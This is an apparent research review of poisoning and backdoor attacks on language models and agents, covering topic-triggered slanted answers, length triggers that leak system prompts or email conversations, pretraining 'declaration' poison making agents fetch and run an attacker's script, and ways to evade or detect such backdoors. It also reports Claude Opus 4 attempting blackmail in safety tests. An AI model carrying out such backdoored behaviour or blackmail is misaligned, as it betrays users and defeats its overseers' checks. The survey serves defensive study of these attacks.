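Entesari and Fazlyab tested the method on three open models with 4 to 9 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each on sentiment analysis, news classification or school mathematics, using 1,000 examples, half of them harmful in the main comparison. They compared the method with seven earlier defences and report that it consistently outperformed them. A poison rate of 50% is a harsh test of whether refusals survive, but a customer with a legitimate task would rarely upload such data.

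The method was not designed for triggers, and the harmful examples in these tests had none. A model with a jailbreak backdoor still responds safely to ordinary harmful requests, so it could stay within the limit while complying whenever the trigger appears. Li and colleagues found more generally that defences built for one phase of fine-tuning rarely work against attacks from another. The uploaded data may be better evidence of triggered poison than the model's answers. Tan and colleagues suggest searching the data for words that recur at the start or end of prompts, though an attacker could make this harder by using several triggers.

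## Backdoored behaviour planted in fine-tuning

An attacker can use a trigger to do more than remove refusals. The trigger could make a chatbot speak badly of a politician, reveal its operator's confidential instructions, or email a user's conversation to a stranger. These behaviours all demand more of the model than gibberish does, because the answer has to fit whatever the user asked.

Fine-tuning data suits backdoors because each example is already a prompt with a response. An attacker can put the condition in the prompt and the behaviour in the response, in the format the finished model will use. Fine-tuning datasets are also small, so poisoning a given fraction of one takes less data. Fifty-two examples make up 0.1% of a 52,000-example instruction set, whereas 0.1% of Olmo 3's pretraining run would be 5.9 billion tokens.

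### Slanted answers on a chosen topic

*Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection* (Yan, Yadav and colleagues, 2023) is an early demonstration. The attacker picks a situation, such as any question about Joe Biden, and an instruction, such as one to describe him negatively. A successfully poisoned model answers questions in that situation as if the user had added the instruction, and answers everything else normally. Because the trigger is a topic, ordinary users set it off without knowing, and the attack misleads them.

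The team fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on Alpaca, a public set of 52,000 instructions and answers, after replacing some examples with poisoned ones. Each paired an ordinary question about the topic with a slanted answer, without mentioning the hidden instruction. ChatGPT then rated the model's answers to 200 new questions on the topic as positive, neutral or negative.

With 52 poisoned examples, negative answers about Biden rose from 0% to 40%. Half as many examples raised the rate to 26%, and 520 raised it to 44.5%. Adding more than 520 did not increase it further. Some of the test questions, such as which president Biden served under, cannot be answered negatively.

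The share of negative answers rose from zero only on this topic, since the clean model already gave some negative answers on the other two. The table shows the share with 520 poisoned examples. The last column is for the stronger OpenAI model that wrote the poisoned answers, with the instruction in its prompt.

| Topic | Clean model | Clean model, given the instruction | Poisoned model | Stronger model, given the instruction |
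|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joe Biden | 0.0% | 11.0% | 44.5% | 44.0% |
| OpenAI | 6.0% | 21.0% | 72.0% | 76.5% |
| Abortion | 10.0% | 25.5% | 32.0% | 34.0% |

The poisoned model was about as negative as the stronger model that received the instruction openly, so the attack was nearly as effective as it could be. The model's sentiment was hardest to shift on abortion. Yan and colleagues suggest this is because the pretraining data contains much more discussion of abortion than of OpenAI, which was a fairly new subject at the time. Similarly, false facts are easier to plant in a finished model when they don't contradict what it learned in pretraining.

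A more arbitrary behaviour, inserting a fixed, harmless line into any Python code the model wrote, needed more poison. The attack began to work only at about 260 poisoned examples. With 520, the line appeared in 39.6% of answers, compared with 95.7% when the stronger model was openly instructed to insert it. Only 3% of answers to Java questions contained the line, so the model had learned the condition fairly precisely. The attack was weaker on a 13-billion-parameter model.

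Yan and colleagues then had ChatGPT score the training examples for quality and dropped those with low scores. A slanted answer to a neutral question looks like a poor answer, so this removed most of the poison in most settings. In four of seven settings, the behaviour fell to about the level of a clean model. Poison adapted to the scorer would probably get past it more often, as it did in Li, Chen and colleagues' refusal experiments. Adding a request for unbiased answers to the prompt did almost nothing to reduce the bias on the slanted topics.

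All of these rates come from models straight after SFT, with no DPO or RL to follow.

### A trigger made of length

A defender can look for a topic trigger in the text, but *MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026) uses the length of the input as its trigger. A transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, needs separate information about the order of the tokens in its prompt. That information also reflects the prompt's length, so a model can learn to behave differently once a prompt passes a certain length.

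The basic test was news classification, in which the poisoned examples paired long articles with a label the attacker chose. With 90 poisoned examples, the model gave long inputs that label 91% of the time on average, plus or minus 8.5 points. A clean model would choose it about a quarter of the time. The attack worked on four open models with about 4 to 7 billion parameters, and accuracy on short inputs barely changed.

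To check that the model was responding to length and not to something else in the poisoned articles, the team gave it short texts and altered only the position information. Tripling the apparent distance between tokens triggered the backdoor every time, although the texts were no longer than 60 tokens. Adding padding that the model ignores had no effect.

The team also planted a backdoor that leaks the system prompt, an operator's hidden instructions to the model. They used ten common system prompts in the poison and tested the backdoor on ones the model had never seen. With the threshold at 64 tokens, the model already leaked the exact instructions in 15% of cases at 60 tokens, and in every case from 67 tokens onwards. It could also copy system prompts made of random characters, though less reliably. Zhang and colleagues had not tested this kind of theft in their pretraining experiment.

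Another version needs no attacker present when the model is in use. The team trained a model to email the conversation to the attacker, using a tool call (a command to outside software), once the conversation grows long. In simulated conversations, the model did this 1% of the time below 500 tokens and in 24 of 32 trials above 700 tokens. The researchers compared only the first 30 tokens of each email with the real conversation. An application that asks the user before sending anything would still stop the leak.

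Wen and colleagues then fine-tuned the prompt-leaking model on clean news classification, which was unrelated to the coding data they had used to plant the backdoor. The attack's success rate fell to about 40%. Accuracy on the news task was 91.55%, almost the same as the 91.68% of a model that had never had the backdoor, so a customer who adapted the poisoned model would see nothing wrong. The 40% figure is for the prompt leak, and a backdoor planted with 90 examples might not last as long. Training on news articles also does little to discourage the leak, so this is a much gentler test than a developer's DPO or RL.

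A length trigger is more vulnerable than a rare string because ordinary datasets contain long prompts with normal answers. Mixing in 100 such examples reduced the success rate of a trigger that required one exact length to 78%, from 97% with 20 examples. A trigger that fired at any length above a threshold still worked 95% of the time. A real instruction set could contain thousands of long prompts, and nobody has shown that the backdoor would survive that many.

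### When clean data strengthens the poison

Long clean prompts weaken a length trigger, as one would expect. In the experiments of *Homeopathic Learning*, clean data had the opposite effect. Poisoned examples that did almost nothing on their own planted a backdoor once the researchers added clean examples of the same kind. The main experiment had three steps:

1. The researchers told Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to answer only in German. They then had it continue lists of numbers for users who gave a particular first name. They kept 5,000 answers, all bare lists of numbers without a single German word.
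2. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of Qwen3-8B on those 5,000 examples. When they asked it ordinary questions, it never answered in German, even if the prompt contained the name.
3. They fine-tuned another copy on the same 5,000 examples plus 100,000 number lists that the model had written without the German instruction, for users with other names or none. This copy answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt contained the name, and never when it did not.

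Longer training does not explain the change. Training on the poison alone for as many steps as the full mixture produced no German, and training on twenty times as much poison without clean data produced at most 4% German.

Number lists can pass on a habit of answering in German because both models start from the same weights, an effect that researchers call subliminal learning. Dilution also strengthened poison that did not depend on subliminal learning:

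| Behaviour | Poisoned examples | Rate with poison alone | Rate with clean data added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering in German | 5,000 | 0% | 72.0% |
| Writing like someone from the 19th century, after training on archaic bird names | 600 | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Giving misaligned answers, after training on examples that cheat on a task's scoring | 970 alone, 194 in the mixture | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Misreading digits marked with a white patch (a small image classifier) | 500 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

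The change in misaligned answers is much smaller than the other changes, and the untrained model already gave such answers 4.3% of the time. In that experiment, the trigger was a prompt that explicitly asked for the cheating. Developers sometimes add such prompts to bad examples so that the model associates the behaviour with the request and behaves well without it.

The researchers attribute the effect to an ambiguity in the poisoned examples. The task (continuing a list) and the trigger (the name) always occur together, so either could account for the trait. Fine-tuning tends to favour explanations that need only small changes to the model, and the task is a much larger part of each prompt than the name, so the model ties the trait to the task. An ordinary question that contains the name has no list of numbers, so the trait doesn't appear. Adding clean examples, which contain the task without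 the trait, rules out the task and leaves the name as the explanation.

They express this as a simple regression model, which gives the share L of the trait that appears when a chat prompt contains the trigger:

L = 1 ÷ (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c))

n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent the pull towards the original model's behaviour on the task and on the trigger, respectively. With a = 50 and c = 1,500, the formula gives 3% for 5,000 poisoned examples alone and 76% when 100,000 closely matched clean ones are added. The researchers chose these constants for illustration, so the formula supports the shape of the effect but not its size. It also can't explain why a different model, Gemma-3-4b-it, learned the German trigger from 50,000 poisoned examples with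 no clean data.

The clean data has to resemble the poison. When general instruction data replaced the number lists, the German answers disappeared. In the cheating experiment, general instructions raised misaligned answers only to 9.7%, and school mathematics problems had no effect. The number of poisoned examples also matters. Qwen3-8B needed about 500 of them to learn the backdoor when mixed with 100,000 clean examples, so the poison is small only as a share of the dataset. The language-model experiments used two small models and nearly always trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole model.

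This may also explain why the amount of clean data made so little difference to Souly and colleagues' refusal backdoor. Their training data included refusals of harmful requests without the trigger, so the model could compare requests with and without it from the start.

These results undermine two ways of checking a dataset. Reading examples one at a time fails if no example displays the trait, and a quality scorer would probably accept a correctly formatted list of numbers. Training a test model on one supplier's data can also fail, because the bad behaviour may emerge only after the developer mixes that data with the rest. A developer would have to test a model trained on the full mixture, using prompts that contain whatever distinguishes one supplier's examples from the others. Removing those distinguishing features before mixing, for instance by giving every source the same template,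 might prevent the effect, but the researchers haven't tested this.

### Poisoned datasets and tampered checkpoints

An attacker can infiltrate a company that supplies annotations or, as Yan and colleagues point out, publish a poisoned dataset and promote it until developers adopt it. ServiceNow's *Down the rabbit hole of back doors in the AI supply chain* reports that adversaries can easily plant hidden backdoors in AI agents through the process developers use to improve them. Agents are attractive targets because they act on the user's behalf, often by running commands on a computer.

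In *Trained to betray* (November 2026), Microsoft security researchers Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues discuss how poisoned datasets and checkpoints for coding agents can lead to remote code execution, in which an attacker's code runs on the victim's machine. Filtering or rewriting the examples might help a victim who trains on a poisoned dataset, but a poisoned checkpoint already contains the backdoor, so inspecting the victim's own training data will not reveal it. The attacker may have trained the checkpoint on poisoned data or edited its weights directly.

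In the same week, Microsoft demonstrated the editing route with a technique called Lazarus, which uses no training data. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) reports that researchers changed fewer than ten neurons that rarely activate. The edited model ran the attacker's command when the trigger appeared and otherwise passed standard safety tests. The trigger could be as ordinary as a change of date. An attacker needs write access to the stored weights, for example through a compromised account. Microsoft says it has not seen attackers use the technique.

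A coding model's trigger can also be the codebase it is working on rather than an odd string, as in AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*. A tester who used only other codebases would never see the backdoor. AISLE also cites a 2025 experiment in which about 20 poisoned samples among 450,000 were enough to backdoor a code model.

### Finding a backdoor after fine-tuning

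Ordinary prompts rarely set off a backdoor, so one way to detect one is to reconstruct the trigger from the model itself. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), by Microsoft researchers, takes this approach. AI News reports that they tested their scanner on 47 backdoored models, including versions of Phi-4, Llama 3 and Gemma. The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models (88%) whose backdoor produced a fixed output, and it flagged none of 13 clean models. For models backdoored to write insecure code, it reconstructed working triggers in most cases.

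Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-positive rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13. The rate matters a great deal if backdoors are rare. Suppose one model in a thousand on a public hub is backdoored. A scanner that catches 88% of backdoored models and wrongly flags only 1% of clean ones would flag about eleven clean models for every backdoored one it caught.

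Triggers without a fixed string also give defences that examine text much less to work with. Wen and colleagues tried three existing methods on their length backdoor:

- ONION deletes surprising words from the input. At its harshest setting the attack still succeeded 90.5% of the time, and the small drop came only from shortening the input.
- BAIT searches a model for a suspicious target output. It flagged neither the backdoored models nor the clean ones.
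- STRIP mixes other text into the input and checks whether the answers become unusually uniform. It worked only when the added text pushed the input past the length threshold.

The researchers do not claim that the backdoor is undetectable. A tester who thinks to check length can ask the same question at many lengths and look for a sudden change in the answer.

If the original model is available, an auditor can compare it with the fine-tuned version. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) tested several ways to make this comparison, using backdoors they had planted in Qwen3.5-4B. Their best method subtracts the original weights from the fine-tuned ones, finds the directions that changed most in each layer, and translates each direction into a ranked list of words. For a model trained to bring whales into its answers, "whale" should rank near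 the top. The method ranked a word that identified the backdoor among its first ten in 11 of 12 settings.

The score is for comparing methods and isn't a detection rate, because the researchers knew which word to look for and a real auditor would not. They also trained control models on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. A related method, which looks for the trigger instead of the behaviour, ranked the trigger as high in a control model as in the backdoored one. A suspicious word can therefore show only that the fine-tuning data contained it, and the auditor still has to check whether it changes the model's behaviour.

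An earlier method, Watch the Weights, has stronger reported figures. It uses the changed directions to monitor a model in use, and on some backdoors it stopped up to 100% of triggered requests while wrongly flagging fewer than 1% of others. These rates are for individual requests, so they are not comparable with the Microsoft scanner's rates for whole models.

Microsoft recommends comparing a model's weights with the originals to defend against Lazarus as well. Ordinary fine-tuning changes weights broadly, while implanting a neuron changes a few of them by a large amount. Microsoft also found that advanced AI agents can spot such edits. In ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, Kevin Kirkwood of the security company Exabeam objects that Microsoft gave no detection rates, false-positive rates or costs for this kind of audit. He adds that catching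 experimental edits doesn't show that an audit would catch an attacker who had designed the edits to evade it.

Petrowitsch and colleagues tested whether a backdoor could evade their own detection methods. In some fine-tuning runs, they penalised the model for diverging from the original on prompts without the trigger. Comparing the two models' outputs or internal activations on ordinary text then mostly missed the backdoor, but comparing their weights still worked. Reordering the network's hidden units, which leaves its behaviour unchanged, made the weight comparison fail but not the others. No method worked against both evasions, so an auditor would need to compare weights as well as outputs or activations.

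## Behaviour planted in pretraining by statements rather than examples

An attacker who posts text on the web, unlike one with access to fine-tuning data, doesn't know the finished model's chat format. Hu and colleagues still managed, through pretraining data alone, to plant a backdoor that made a model take a particular action when it saw a trigger. The attack worked far better when the poisoned text only stated that the trigger called for the action than when it included examples of the action.

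### Demonstration and declaration poison

The team built command-line agents, models that turn a plain-language request into a terminal command. The attacker wants the agent to respond to the trigger with one particular command, which downloads a script from the attacker's server and runs it. The attacker can replace the script at any time, even long after training has finished, without changing the command.

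The experiments used two kinds of trigger. The first was a rare string that doesn't occur in ordinary text, so the attacker has to put it somewhere the agent will read, such as a web page. The second was a string that already appears in the victim's work, in this case in the file paths of one targeted organisation. The victim's own requests then set off the backdoor, and the attacker needs no access to the victim's machines.

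They also tested two ways of writing the poison, as demonstrations and as declarations. The demonstrations were conversations with the trigger in the user's turn and the command in the assistant's reply, following Zhang and colleagues' design. These conversations used 32 public chat formats, but not the one the finished agents would use. The declarations were ordinary technical documents that mentioned, as a fact about how some system works, that the trigger calls for the command.

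Hu and colleagues suggest that examples teach a response pattern, while statements teach something closer to a belief. Clean post-training can overwrite the pattern because it shows normal responses in the same kinds of conversation. It also shows the agent how to use a terminal but never contradicts the planted rule, so the agent can still act on that rule in a chat format that the poison never used. The idea comes from synthetic document finetuning.

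### What survived post-training

The team pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens from FineWeb, with 0.1% poison at random positions. Post-training used only clean data and consisted of SFT on about 150,000 examples, nearly half of them about terminal commands, then DPO on safety preferences, then RL on terminal tasks with automatic checks. The team trained three models with different random seeds for each combination of size, trigger and poison design.

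For each trigger, they wrote about 1,000 new requests and sampled 32 answers to each. An answer counted as a success if it contained the command with the attacker's address. The table gives the success rates after RL, averaged over the three seeds, with the lowest and highest seed's rates in brackets.

| Trigger | Parameters | Declaration, Pass@32 | Declaration, single answer | Demonstration, Pass@32 |
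|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary string | 0.6 billion | 13.1% (0.5–30.6) | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| | 1.7 billion | 51.9% (24.4–83.5) | 10.9% | 0.3% |
| | 4 billion | 92.7% (87.9–96.7) | 50.9% | 3.2% |
| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 2.1% (0.0–3.6) | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| | 1.7 billion | 4.0% (0.3–9.4) | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| | 4 billion | 10.5% (3.8–20.0) | 1.8% | 0.0% |

In the largest model, declaration poison was far more successful than example poison, at 92.7% against 3.2% with the ordinary string and 10.5% against 0.0% with the rare one. Its success also grew with model size, most clearly for the ordinary string, where even the weakest 4-billion-parameter model did better than the strongest 1.7-billion-parameter one. For the rare string, the ranges for adjacent model sizes always overlap.

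After SFT taught the largest models the chat format, the later stages hardly changed the ordinary-string rate, which was 92.0% after SFT, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after RL. The team had kept the file paths in the test requests out of the poison. Paths that did appear in the poison gave almost the same rate (92.2% after SFT), so the models had learned a general pattern rather than a list of paths.

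Standard benchmarks did not reveal the poisoning. The 4-billion-parameter poisoned models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for an unpoisoned one. On a test of terminal commands after RL, the models with declaration poison exactly matched the reference answer 11.5% of the time, compared with 11.9% for the unpoisoned model. All of these models are weak agents by current standards.

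Models pretrained without poison never issued the command, with or without the trigger. After post-training, the poisoned models never issued it on 300 ordinary terminal requests. For the rare-string trigger, the team also reran the test requests without the trigger or with a harmless identifier in its place, and the command appeared in at most 0.06% of answers.

The ordinary string has no matching control, though it needs one more than the rare string does. Its test requests ask the agent to set something up, and one published example mentions a remote set-up script, so downloading and running a script is already a sensible answer. The rare-string tests excluded requests of that kind. Some of the gap between 92.7% and 10.5% may therefore come from the requests and not the trigger. Giving the poisoned models the same set-up requests with an unrelated file path would show how much of the effect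 depends on the path, and how much on a general habit of fetching set-up scripts from the attacker's address.

### Why statements might work better than examples

Fine-tuning research had already shown that a model can act on a description it has only read. In *Taken out of context* (2023), researchers fine-tuned models on descriptions of chatbots and tested whether the models could then behave as described. The largest GPT-3 model did so 17% of the time when the data contained paraphrases of each description, against about 2% without this training. Training without paraphrases gave no improvement over that baseline. Accuracy rose with model size, though even the smallest models could recall descriptions they struggled to act on. Hu and colleagues, who varied the topic and style of their documents heavily, found the same increase with model size.

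*Tell, don't show* (2023) found the opposite. When its experiments combined demonstrations with descriptions that implied different behaviour, the descriptions had less influence, with no clear trend by model size. The experiments included no later clean training, so both findings could be right if demonstrations have an effect that is stronger at first but fades faster.

The agent experiment doesn't show this fading. Demonstration poison had almost no measurable effect at any stage, including straight after pretraining. But the team always tested in the finished agents' chat format, which the pretrained models had not yet learned. Giving those models the trigger in the formats that the poison used would show whether they learned the command and later training removed it, as the team's account has it, or they never learned it.

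The declaration poison was also more varied, with 50 styles to the demonstration poison's 20. This may matter, because the effect in *Taken out of context* depended on paraphrasing. Hu and colleagues do not report asking the models about the planted rule, which would test directly for a belief. They offer their account only as a possible explanation, which is all the evidence so far supports.

One later experiment does support the idea that statements can prepare a model for training that follows. In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) trained GPT-4o on descriptions of a fictional chatbot, without any sample dialogue. When they trained it step by step to behave like that chatbot, it took on more of the behaviour than it would have without the descriptions. Unlike clean post-training, though, their second round of training rewarded the behaviour.

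Anthropic has described something similar happening by accident. Palat's *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that Anthropic believes Claude Opus 4's blackmail attempts in safety tests originally came from web text portraying AI as evil and keen to survive. Anthropic says that training on demonstrations of good behaviour was not enough to fix this, and that teaching the model why the behaviour was wrong worked better. This is weaker evidence than the poisoning experiments, because Anthropic was diagnosing its own model and had no version trained without such text for comparison.

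### One attempt or thirty-two

The choice between Pass@32 and a single answer matters a lot for the rare string, where the average was 1.8%, but hardly at all for the ordinary string, where the largest models issued the command in about half of single answers.

The strongest of the three largest models shows how the two rates relate. With the rare string present, 4.0% of its answers contained the command. If every request had carried that same chance, Pass@32 would have been:

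1 − (1 − 0.04)³² ≈ 73%

The measured Pass@32 was 20%, meaning the agent issued the command at least once in 32 tries on a fifth of the requests and never on the rest. On that fifth, it issued the command about one time in five.

The team justifies Pass@32 by arguing that a deployed agent meets the trigger many times. But those encounters would mostly involve different requests, so the calculation should use the single-answer rate. Over 32 different requests, the strongest model would have about a 73% chance of issuing the command at least once, and the weakest, with a single-answer rate of 0.2%, about 6%. Pass@32 may therefore understate what a patient attacker would achieve. The variation between seeds is a bigger problem than the measure, because a developer trains one model and nobody knows in advance how often it will issue the command.

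### Smaller doses and larger models

The paper's claim that the attack still works at a poison rate of 0.0005% rests on one model's 1.4% Pass@32, or roughly 22 commands in 32,000 answers. The model produced none on the same tasks without the trigger, so the poison had an effect, but a very small one. The next table gives Pass@32 after RL for all the lower doses, each from a single training run. A dash means the team did not run that test.

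| Trigger | Parameters | Corpus (tokens) | 250 documents | 2,500 documents | 50,000 documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| | 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 0.0% | – | 20.8% |
| | 4 billion | 100 billion | – | 1.4% | 0.8% |
| Ordinary string | 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 0.0% | 0.0% | – |
| | 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 0.0% | 0.0% | – |
| | 4 billion | 100 billion | 0.0% | – | – |

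The attack failed in all five tests with 250 documents, the number that was enough for Souly and colleagues' gibberish trigger. Its documents are only about 200 tokens each, so 250 of them contain about an eighth as much text as the gibberish poison did.

The 20.8% result is odd because that model was trained on 50,000 poisoned documents, a tenth as many as the 1.7-billion-parameter models in the main experiment, yet its rate was five times their 4.0% average. The smaller corpus may have helped, or this may have been a lucky seed. A single run isn't enough to tell which, and the same caution applies to every other cell in the table.

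The ordinary string is the more dangerous trigger, but it has the least evidence at low doses. Nobody has tested it between 2,500 documents and the roughly 500,000 of the main experiment, so the number an attacker would need is unknown within a factor of 200. It also isn't known whether the number of poisoned documents matters or their share of the training data. If the share matters, poisoning 0.1% of Olmo 3's pretraining run would take about 30 million documents.

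Hu and colleagues argue that filters would need to catch nearly all of the poison, because so little of it suffices. Their own lower doses are mixed on this. In the 4-billion-parameter model, removing nine tenths of the poison cut Pass@32 from 20.0% to 0.8%, so a filter that caught 90% would have been very useful. (The 20.0% comes from the strongest of the three seeds, which exaggerates the fall.)

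They also argue that declaration poison gives filters little to detect, since it reads like ordinary documentation. But each of those documents has to contain the command with the attacker's address. A developer could count how often the corpus tells readers to download and run a script from the same address, and an unfamiliar address with hundreds of thousands of mentions would stand out. The team added the poison to an already filtered corpus, so the experiment doesn't test this or any other filter. It doesn't test synthetic rewriting either. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting preserves most claims but destroys most exact strings, and this poison depends on both its claim and its exact command.

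Hu and colleagues expect production models to be at least as vulnerable as the largest model they tested, because success was still rising at 4 billion parameters. Three sizes are weak evidence about models orders of magnitude larger. All three models also trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so the smallest got about 167 tokens per parameter and the largest 25, and the trend could reflect that difference as well as size. Graf and colleagues' brand preferences showed the opposite trend, with larger models losing more of the poison's effect during SFT.

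The pipeline was also lighter than a commercial one. DPO used 9,369 preference pairs about safety in conversation, unrelated to terminal commands, and RL used 200 training tasks. The pipeline had no midtraining phase, and the team says it is unknown how poison would fare in one.

For the usual pairing, the most important limit is that the planted command is fixed. Backdoored behaviour was assigned to fine-tuning because complex behaviour needs examples, but this behaviour is one memorised line in response to a recognisable cue. It is harder than producing gibberish, because the agent has to write a working command in the middle of a task. A judge model found that 98.5% of the commands triggered by the ordinary string would run as written, and 93.7% of those triggered by the rare one. The team didn't try to plant commands that adapt to the system the agent finds, or to make a coding agent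 insert a flaw suited to each codebase. They call the second particularly concerning and leave open whether pretraining poison could plant it.

### A trigger that never appears in the corpus

Declaration poison has to state the trigger and the command somewhere in the corpus. But in *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues (2026) pretrained models to give a secret response to a secret prompt when neither appeared in the training data. They intended this as a defence. A dataset's owner could add such poison before publishing the dataset, and later question a suspect model to find out whether its developer had used the data.

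The method relies on how training works. Each piece of text pushes the model's weights in some direction, called its gradient. Starting from a model they had trained themselves, the team worked out the direction in which the secret prompt and response would push the weights. They then searched for other sequences of tokens that together push in nearly the same direction, by maximising the cosine similarity between the two:

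cos(gradient of the secret, sum of the gradients of the poisoned texts)

A value of 1 would mean that training on the poison changes the model exactly as training on the secret would. The poisoned texts share no sequence of words with the secret, so preventing the model from repeating its training data would not block the response.

The secrets were random tokens, so the owner can test for them by checking whether they appear among the 20 tokens that the model ranks as most likely at each step of the response. With a vocabulary of 49,136 tokens, a model that never saw the poison would rank any given secret token in its top 20 by chance with a probability of 20 ÷ 49,136, or 0.04%. The probability that four one-token secrets would all appear by chance is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴, which is why the reported p-values are so small. The p-values measure how sure the owner can be that the poison had an effect,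 but that effect can be slight, since a token can be among the top 20 without the model ever choosing it.

Bouaziz and colleagues trained models with 135 million, 360 million and 1.4 billion parameters on 5 or 10 billion tokens, about 0.003% of them poisoned. For five-token secrets, the share of secret tokens among the model's top 20 predictions was 20% for the smallest model, 80% for the middle one and 100% for the largest, which reached a p-value of about 10⁻⁵⁵. Scores on general benchmarks didn't change significantly. The shares stayed the same after further training on a billion clean tokens, but those tokens were more text of the same kind, not the conversations used in SFT or DPO.

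The amount of poison seemed to matter more than its proportion of the training data. With the poison kept at roughly 120,000 tokens, the 360-million-parameter model's top-20 share stayed at 25% when the team doubled the training data and fell to 20% when they quadrupled it. This agrees with Souly and colleagues' results for gibberish and the German trigger, but it comes from a single secret, and a model of the same size had reached 80% at the same poison rate in the other test.

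The poisoned texts look like strings of unrelated words, and a standard quality classifier marked all of them as low quality. The method also needs a model similar to the target's and knowledge of the target's tokenizer. When the team retrained with a different tokenizer, the top-20 share was still 59%, but the statistical guarantee no longer held. *Winter Soldier* leaves nothing in the corpus that a developer could search for, but its texts fail an ordinary quality filter. Declaration poison reads like normal documentation but has to spell out the attacker's command.

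### Checking actions before they run

Hu and colleagues conclude that developers can't guarantee clean pretraining data, and that the more practical defence is to check what an agent is about to do. Whatever the trigger was, the attack succeeds only if the machine runs the command. They list several ways of checking:

- running the agent in a sandbox (an isolated environment) with only the permissions that it needs;
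- allowing only approved commands, or asking a person to confirm risky ones;
- screening each command with a classifier before it runs.

Such checks are most useful when the trigger is an ordinary string such as a file path, because an agent would be useless if every file path were removed from its input. Help Net Security reports that Microsoft gives similar advice for agents whose weights an attacker may have edited, and also recommends limiting outbound network traffic. That limit would stop this attack, since the agent couldn't fetch the attacker's script.

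Microsoft's other main recommendation, comparing a model's weights with the original, doesn't help if the poison was in the pretraining data. The original model already contains the backdoor, so there is no clean version to compare against.

The team tested none of these defences. Human approval is probably the weakest of them against the ordinary string, because a user who has asked the agent to set up a server expects it to download a set-up script and may approve the command without checking the address closely. A list of approved addresses doesn't depend on the user's attention, but it wouldn't stop a coding agent from writing a subtle security flaw, because the harmful action is then an edit to a file, which is what the user asked for.

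## How alignment training removes, keeps or brings out poison

In experiments so far, alignment training has removed some behaviours planted in pretraining, left others in place and made at least one much stronger. Because it doesn't reliably remove them, checking an agent's commands before they run still matters.

### Three effects

A simple account fits most of these results. It says that the fate of a planted behaviour depends on how the alignment data bear on it:

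- Alignment training removes what its data contradict. Refusal bypass is the usual example, because safety data show the model refusing the very requests that the poison taught it to answer.
- It keeps what its data never touch. Clean conversations don't contain a gibberish trigger, so they give the model no other response to it.
- It brings out what needed the chat format to show. Hu and colleagues' agent backdoor was usually weak after pretraining and strong after SFT.

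No team has tested this account as a whole, and some parts have much better evidence than others. The best-supported part is that alignment training removes poisoned behavior that it contradicts. Souly and colleagues' German trigger worked nearly every time until they trained the models to answer German questions in English, after which it almost never worked. Refusal bypass is a weaker example than it looks, because the poisoned models may never have learned to give harmful answers.

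Gibberish triggers survive SFT and DPO, but the explanation for this is conjecture, and two results count against it. Souly and colleagues' fine-tuned refusal backdoor almost disappeared during further training on harmless examples that contained neither the trigger nor any refusals. SFT also removed most of the brand preferences that Graf and colleagues planted, although chat and safety data presumably contain few comparisons of Citroen with Renault. Apparently, a behaviour can fade because training on other things changes the weights behind it. How firmly the poison took hold and how long the later training lasts probably matter too.

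The agent backdoor grew stronger during SFT, but the cause is unclear. Hu and colleagues think the pretrained models responded weakly because they had not yet learned the chat format. However, one of the three largest models with the ordinary-string trigger already had a Pass@32 of 85.0% before any SFT, while another had 1.3%. Nearly half the SFT examples were about terminal commands, so the backdoor may instead have grown stronger because the models learned to answer with commands, whatever the format. Running SFT on general conversation alone would separate these explanations.

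### What SFT, DPO and RL each did

Hu and colleagues measured the same models after every stage, which no other pretraining study has done for all three methods. The table gives Pass@32 for declaration poison, averaged over three seeds.

| Trigger | Parameters | After pretraining | After SFT | After DPO | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary string | 0.6 billion | 8.0% | 14.2% | 15.4% | 13.1% |
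| | 1.7 billion | 2.9% | 55.9% | 56.0% | 51.9% |
| | 4 billion | 30.2% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% |
| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 0.4% | 3.1% | 3.9% | 2.1% |
| | 1.7 billion | 1.1% | 6.8% | 6.9% | 4.0% |
| | 4 billion | 0.4% | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% |

SFT had by far the largest effect, but the same recipe strengthened the backdoor in some models and nearly erased it in one. For the smallest model with the ordinary string, every seed scored at least 3.0% after pretraining, but one scored only 0.2% after SFT.

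DPO moved the averages by at most 1.2 points, but it had little chance to do more because its preference pairs were unrelated to terminal commands. Hu and colleagues ran about 220 updates at one fortieth of their SFT learning rate. Zhang and colleagues also found that their gibberish trigger worked after both SFT and DPO, again with pairs unrelated to the trigger. Neither result shows what DPO would do if its pairs addressed the planted behaviour.

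RL lowered the average in five of the six rows, most noticeably for the rare string. The clean RL tasks did not contain the trigger, so training had no chance to penalise the command. The drop could be gradual forgetting, but the differences are small compared with those between seeds.

*Kerkoporta* (2026) reports a more worrying result for RL, from experiments that used SFT to plant backdoors in coding agents with 4 and 9 billion parameters. The backdoored agents did worse at ordinary tasks, partly because they ran out of time more often, and a developer might have noticed. A short round of RL then repaired the damage but left attack success essentially unchanged. Excluding runs that timed out, the smaller agent was close to the clean model's score after six RL steps, and the larger one was within 0.7 points after twelve.

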